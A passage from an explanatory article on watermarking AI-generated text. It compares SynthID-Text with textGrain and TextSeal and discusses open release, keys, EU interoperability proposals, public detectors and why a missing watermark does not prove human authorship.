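OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source, but had not done so as of October. Meta's researchers tested the method with their own implementation.

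### SynthID-Text as a yardstick

Those tests appear in *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), which presents Meta's improved watermark and compares it with its rivals on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. The researchers adjusted the methods so that repeated answers varied by the same amount under each, then measured how many 200-token answers each method could detect at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. They repeated the test with speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

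| Watermark | Detected with ordinary sampling | Detected with speculative sampling |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

With ordinary sampling, Google's two-year-old SynthID-Text does as well as textGrain, and the two-point gap between it and TextSeal2 is within the margin of error. It also beats the original TextSeal, although Meta's researchers reported in May that TextSeal "strictly dominates" SynthID-Text. Both results may be right, because the earlier comparison used a larger model, 400-token answers and a lower temperature. They show how much a ranking of watermarks depends on the settings. In both comparisons, the researchers were testing a competitor against their own method.

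The second column matters more to a company with millions of users, because slow generation costs it money. When the large model rejects a drafted token, it must supply a replacement. In this test the older methods used a separate key for the last token of each round, which weakened the evidence. OpenAI's procedure for textGrain raised textGrain's score to 84%, but the model then produced about 5% fewer tokens per round. Dathathri and colleagues described the same trade-off in 2024 and offered two variants, one that preserves speed and one that preserves the watermark. The 50% figure therefore applies to one way of running SynthID-Text and may not describe Gemini.

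Sander and colleagues also use concepts from the *Nature* article to design and judge the newer methods. Dathathri and colleagues distinguished between a watermark that preserves the probability of each token and one that preserves the probability of a whole answer. A method can preserve the first but not the second if the same run of words occurs twice. TextSeal can use a modified form of SynthID-Text's remedy, repeated-context masking. When a run of words appears a second time, TextSeal switches to its other key, and it samples without a watermark only from the third occurrence.

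## Whether open release helps or harms the tracing of AI text

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, making the same code available to developers who want to mark their text and to people who want to pass off AI text as their own. Whether this helps or harms tracing depends on what would have happened if Google had kept the method private. Many of the weaknesses critics point out would exist in that case too, because they affect any text watermark.

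### Secret keys and public code

The usual worry about open release is that knowing how a watermark works makes it easier to remove or imitate. At the time of the release, Computing reported that cynics expected bad actors to leave the watermark out or develop tools to remove it. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) argued that text watermarking depends on "security-by-obscurity". He thought the EU's demand for interoperable methods would force companies to publish their methods, so he doubted that text watermarking could survive it.

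SynthID-Text's designers published the method, but the watermark depends on secret keys. Security engineers usually assume that an opponent knows how a system works and lacks only the key, because a company can replace a leaked key much more easily than a leaked design. Without the keys, someone with Google's code can't compute Gemini's g-values, so they can't tell which words the watermark favoured.

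This protection fails if a developer lets its keys leak. The release created this risk for small companies that would otherwise have had no watermark to protect. A forger who obtained such a company's keys could falsely attribute text to it, but would learn nothing about the keys of Google or Anthropic.

Goedecke points out that anyone with a model that doesn't watermark its output, even a tiny one on their own computer, can remove a watermark by asking the model to paraphrase the text. This requires neither the keys nor the code, so it would work just as well against a secret method. It is an argument against relying on text watermarks, but it has little bearing on whether to publish a watermarking method.

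"Trivial" may also be too strong. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) puts watermarks in the middle of a five-point scale for surviving edits, meaning that someone has to change a moderate share of a text of about 200 words before detection suffers. He cites research on another watermark in which paraphrases often kept long enough runs of the original words to carry the signal. He also describes a proof that an attacker can remove any strong watermark, and a later experiment in which watermarks resisted the same attack. Goedecke is probably right about someone who rewrites thoroughly, but too pessimistic about one quick paraphrase of a long essay.

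Publishing the method could do more damage by helping forgers. Puccetti reports that researchers, by querying a model repeatedly, have learned enough about its watermark to forge it without the key. He still gives watermarks the second-best grade for resisting forgery, because forging one takes considerable expertise. Knowing the formula presumably helps a forger work out what kind of pattern to look for. But the *Nature* article also explains the formula, so the code mainly adds convenience.

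Some forgery requires no knowledge of the watermarking method. Someone can reverse the meaning of a watermarked answer by inserting the word "not", and the detector will still attribute the text to the company's model. Puccetti sees a basic conflict here, because a watermark that survives editing lets people falsely attribute statements to a company, while one that breaks at the slightest change is easy to remove.

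Despite these risks, open release helps by letting outsiders test the method. A 2026 analysis of SynthID-Text, for example, found that one of its published scoring rules was weaker than the other. Scoring happens only at detection, so an operator can switch to the better rule without regenerating any text. A secret method might have the same flaw, and the people relying on its results would have no way to find out.

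### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on their own hardware. SynthID-Text adds its watermark in the sampling step, not in the parameters, so a user can leave it out with no loss of quality.

In October 2024, the month of the release, Christ, Gunn and two colleagues wrote in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that sampling-based watermarks were "ill-suited" to open-source models. They proposed putting the watermark into the model's parameters, where a different sampling program can't switch it off. One of the two colleagues, Mariana Raykova, worked at Google.

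The last layer of a language model gives every token a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Christ and colleagues add a small random number to each token's score and build the change into the model, with the list of random numbers serving as the key. If "grey" gets +0.2 and "overcast" gets 0, the odds of "grey" against "overcast" rise by a factor of e<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.22, so the probability of "grey" goes from 40% to about 45%. To test a text, the detector adds up the random numbers for the tokens in it, counting each different token once. The sum should be close to zero for unmarked text and grow with length for marked text.

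The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, removing this watermark damages the model. An attacker must make a change larger than the one that embedded the watermark by a factor of nearly √n, where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary (√n is about 224 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens). In experiments with two models from Meta's OPT family, the researchers reliably detected the watermark in responses of about 300 tokens. Their strongest attack lowered the detection rate to 50% only when it had reduced the quality score to 0 out of 100.

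These results are encouraging, but they depend on assumptions. The attacker must be uncertain about the original parameters, so a developer can never publish the unmarked version, and the method comes too late for open-weight models that are already public. The proof for detection from text covers only attackers who alter the scores in the last layer, and nothing can stop someone who can train a good model of their own. The watermark also favours the same words in every context, whereas the words SynthID-Text favours depend on the preceding tokens.

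Puccetti recommends marking the parameters of open-weight models but considers this less effective than watermarking during sampling. Marking parameters generally requires longer texts, and further training can remove the mark, although most users don't have the hardware for that. He opposes restricting open-weight models as a solution.

None of this makes the release of SynthID-Text harmful. Someone who runs a model privately and wants to hide it would produce unmarked text whether or not Google had published its code. As Mullins explained at the time, Google offered the tool to developers who want to mark their own products' text. Many of those products run on open-weight models. A company that offers such a model as an online service controls the sampling and can turn the watermark on for all its customers. EU law may also require the company to mark the output, and Google's code helps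 it comply even if the model's original developer did nothing.

### One method, many keys

Two companies that both use SynthID-Text can't detect each other's watermarks. Hugging Face suggests sharing a configuration and a detector among models with the same tokenizer, which suits a company with several related models. This wouldn't work directly between companies whose tokenizers differ, because one tokenizer might treat "overcast" as a single token while another splits it into "over" and "cast", which would give different g-values.

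Rival companies would have another reason to refuse to share keys. SynthID-Text uses the same keys to mark and detect text, so each company could forge the others' watermarks. A leak at one company would expose the keys of all of them, and a positive result would no longer show whose model had written the passage.

Puccetti, a researcher at an Italian public institute, studied this problem. The European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, published on 8 May 2026, presents his study, alongside studies on audio and on images and video, as technical evidence for the Code of Practice. Puccetti's conclusions are his own and not official policy.

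He assesses five approaches against requirements drawn from the AI Act. Effectiveness means telling AI text from human text, and robustness includes surviving edits. Reliability covers performing consistently across subjects and resisting forgery. Accessibility means that people can use and understand the results, which he thinks every approach can achieve. Interoperability means that one detection system can handle text from different providers. The table converts some of his verbal grades, which are one expert's judgements rather than measurements, into points from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

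| Approach | Telling AI from human text | Surviving edits | Resisting forgery | Interoperability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark added during sampling | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Mark in the model's parameters | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Digitally signed metadata | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Provider's log of all generated text | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection without any mark | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Signed metadata does best overall, but it is attached to a file such as a PDF and is lost when someone copies the words into an email. Puccetti therefore recommends combining metadata and watermarks for general-purpose chatbots, and possibly adding logs and ordinary AI-text detectors. For sensitive documents such as AI-written medical reports, he prefers metadata.

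Watermarks score 3 for interoperability because another party can detect them only if it knows the algorithm and has private information from the provider. Google's release supplies the algorithm but not the private information. Companies would still have to agree on whom to trust with their keys, or on a way to keep the keys private.

Puccetti's main proposal, a "centralized verifier", is of the second kind. A trusted authority would run a website where anyone could submit a text. The site would first look for signed metadata. If it found none, or couldn't authenticate it, it would send the text to every participating company, and each would run its own detector and return the result. The companies could use different methods and keep their keys secret, which answers Goedecke's objection that interoperability would force them to reveal how their watermarks work.

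Participation would be voluntary, so the site would miss text from companies that stayed out. The site would also send a student's essay or a confidential draft to several AI companies, which some users would find unacceptable. At a workshop in September 2025, participants told the Commission that one central system might demand too much of providers. Puccetti's alternative is to let several approved organisations run verifiers with their own standards. That is easier for the companies, but a reader might have to try more than one verifier.

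Providers that follow the Code of Practice have little time to choose a route to interoperability. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) gives the deadline as February 2027 and advises companies to assess which route suits their systems.

Despite his doubts, Goedecke guessed about a month before the AI Act's marking rule took effect that AI companies, including hosting services such as Fireworks and Groq, would add a SynthID sampler to their systems. He thought they might even settle on one setup and a single detection page hosted in the EU if regulators took interoperability seriously. Anthropic's choice of SynthID-Text partly confirmed his guess, but OpenAI and Meta use their own methods, so a common setup looks less likely than it did when he wrote.

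### Who can use a detector

A company can restrict its detector to its own staff, let outsiders submit texts to it, or publish it for anyone to download. Publishing it is dangerous with SynthID-Text because the detector needs the keys, and anyone who extracted them could forge the watermark. Other researchers have designed watermarks with a public key that can detect the mark but not create it. Puccetti considers these less robust than the best secret-key methods, and a reader would still have to check for each provider's mark separately.

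That leaves a choice between a private detector and a public online one. A private detector helps the company that owns it, but not a teacher or editor who has received a suspicious text. A public one would help them, but it would also help people trying to avoid detection. Goedecke expects such people to keep changing a text until the detector no longer flags it. They could rewrite the text thoroughly without a detector, but with one they would know when they had changed it enough.

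An operator can reduce this feedback by reporting less detailed results. According to Google documentation quoted by Computing, the Bayesian detector can report "watermarked, not watermarked, or uncertain", depending on two thresholds that the operator sets. Someone who sees only these three results learns less from each attempt than someone who sees an exact score. Limiting the number of checks would slow them down further.

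Google has done this for other media. Kohli (2025) announced a verification portal in *SynthID Detector* in May 2025, at first for selected testers. Kohli (2026) announced the public version on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. It recognises SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that support for Apple would follow. Users face a daily limit, and the terms ban automated bulk checking.

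The public portal doesn't check text. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) lists 20 accepted file formats, all for images, video or audio. But Google DeepMind's undated product page, *SynthID*, invites users to upload a "text snippet" as well, which may explain some of the confusion.

A thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, shows the effect on honest users. The developer of a small European game needed to know whether text from Google's paid API met the EU's marking rule. The first reply was that this text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. A later reply corrected this and confirmed that the text was watermarked. The developer could not test either answer, because Google offers no public tool for checking text from its hosted Gemini models. Google's latest reply in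 the thread mentions a detection service for business customers. According to that reply, the service is in private preview for images, and text support is in development with no release date.

Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access to their text detectors, so nobody has yet seen how much a public one would help people avoid detection. False alarms may be as good a reason for caution. Rijo, citing TechCrunch, reports that people make a million SynthID verification requests a day. If a text detector with a 1% false positive rate received as many, and half the texts had no watermark, it would wrongly flag 5,000 texts a day. Puccetti notes that a busy provider might want a rate below one in a million, which would mean fewer than one false alarm every two days.

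Lowering the false positive rate makes a detector miss more watermarked text. For a 200-token passage with 30 layers, a detector that uses the plain average needs a mean g-value of about 0.515 for a false positive rate of 1%, and about 0.531 for one in a million. The stricter detector would miss the many weakly watermarked passages that would fall between these values.

### Why a missing watermark does not show human authorship

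According to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*, Google DeepMind's researchers distinguish between establishing where content came from and detecting whether AI made it. A watermark can show where content came from, but its absence can't establish whether AI made it. Google tells users of its portal that "watermark not detected" does not entirely rule out AI.

A detector may miss AI text because the model never added a watermark or because the company used keys that the detector doesn't have. Short, factual, edited or translated passages may also carry too little of the watermark to detect.

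A negative result leaves considerable doubt even when the detector is for the right model. Suppose a teacher thinks a student is equally likely to have written a 200-token psychology answer herself or copied it from ChatGPT. At the rates OpenAI published for its own watermark, the detector would catch about 80% of copied answers and wrongly flag 1% of those the student wrote. After a negative result, the chance that she copied the answer is still about 17%. If she would have changed enough words in a copied answer to cut the detection rate to 17%, that chance is about 46%, compared with 50% before the test.
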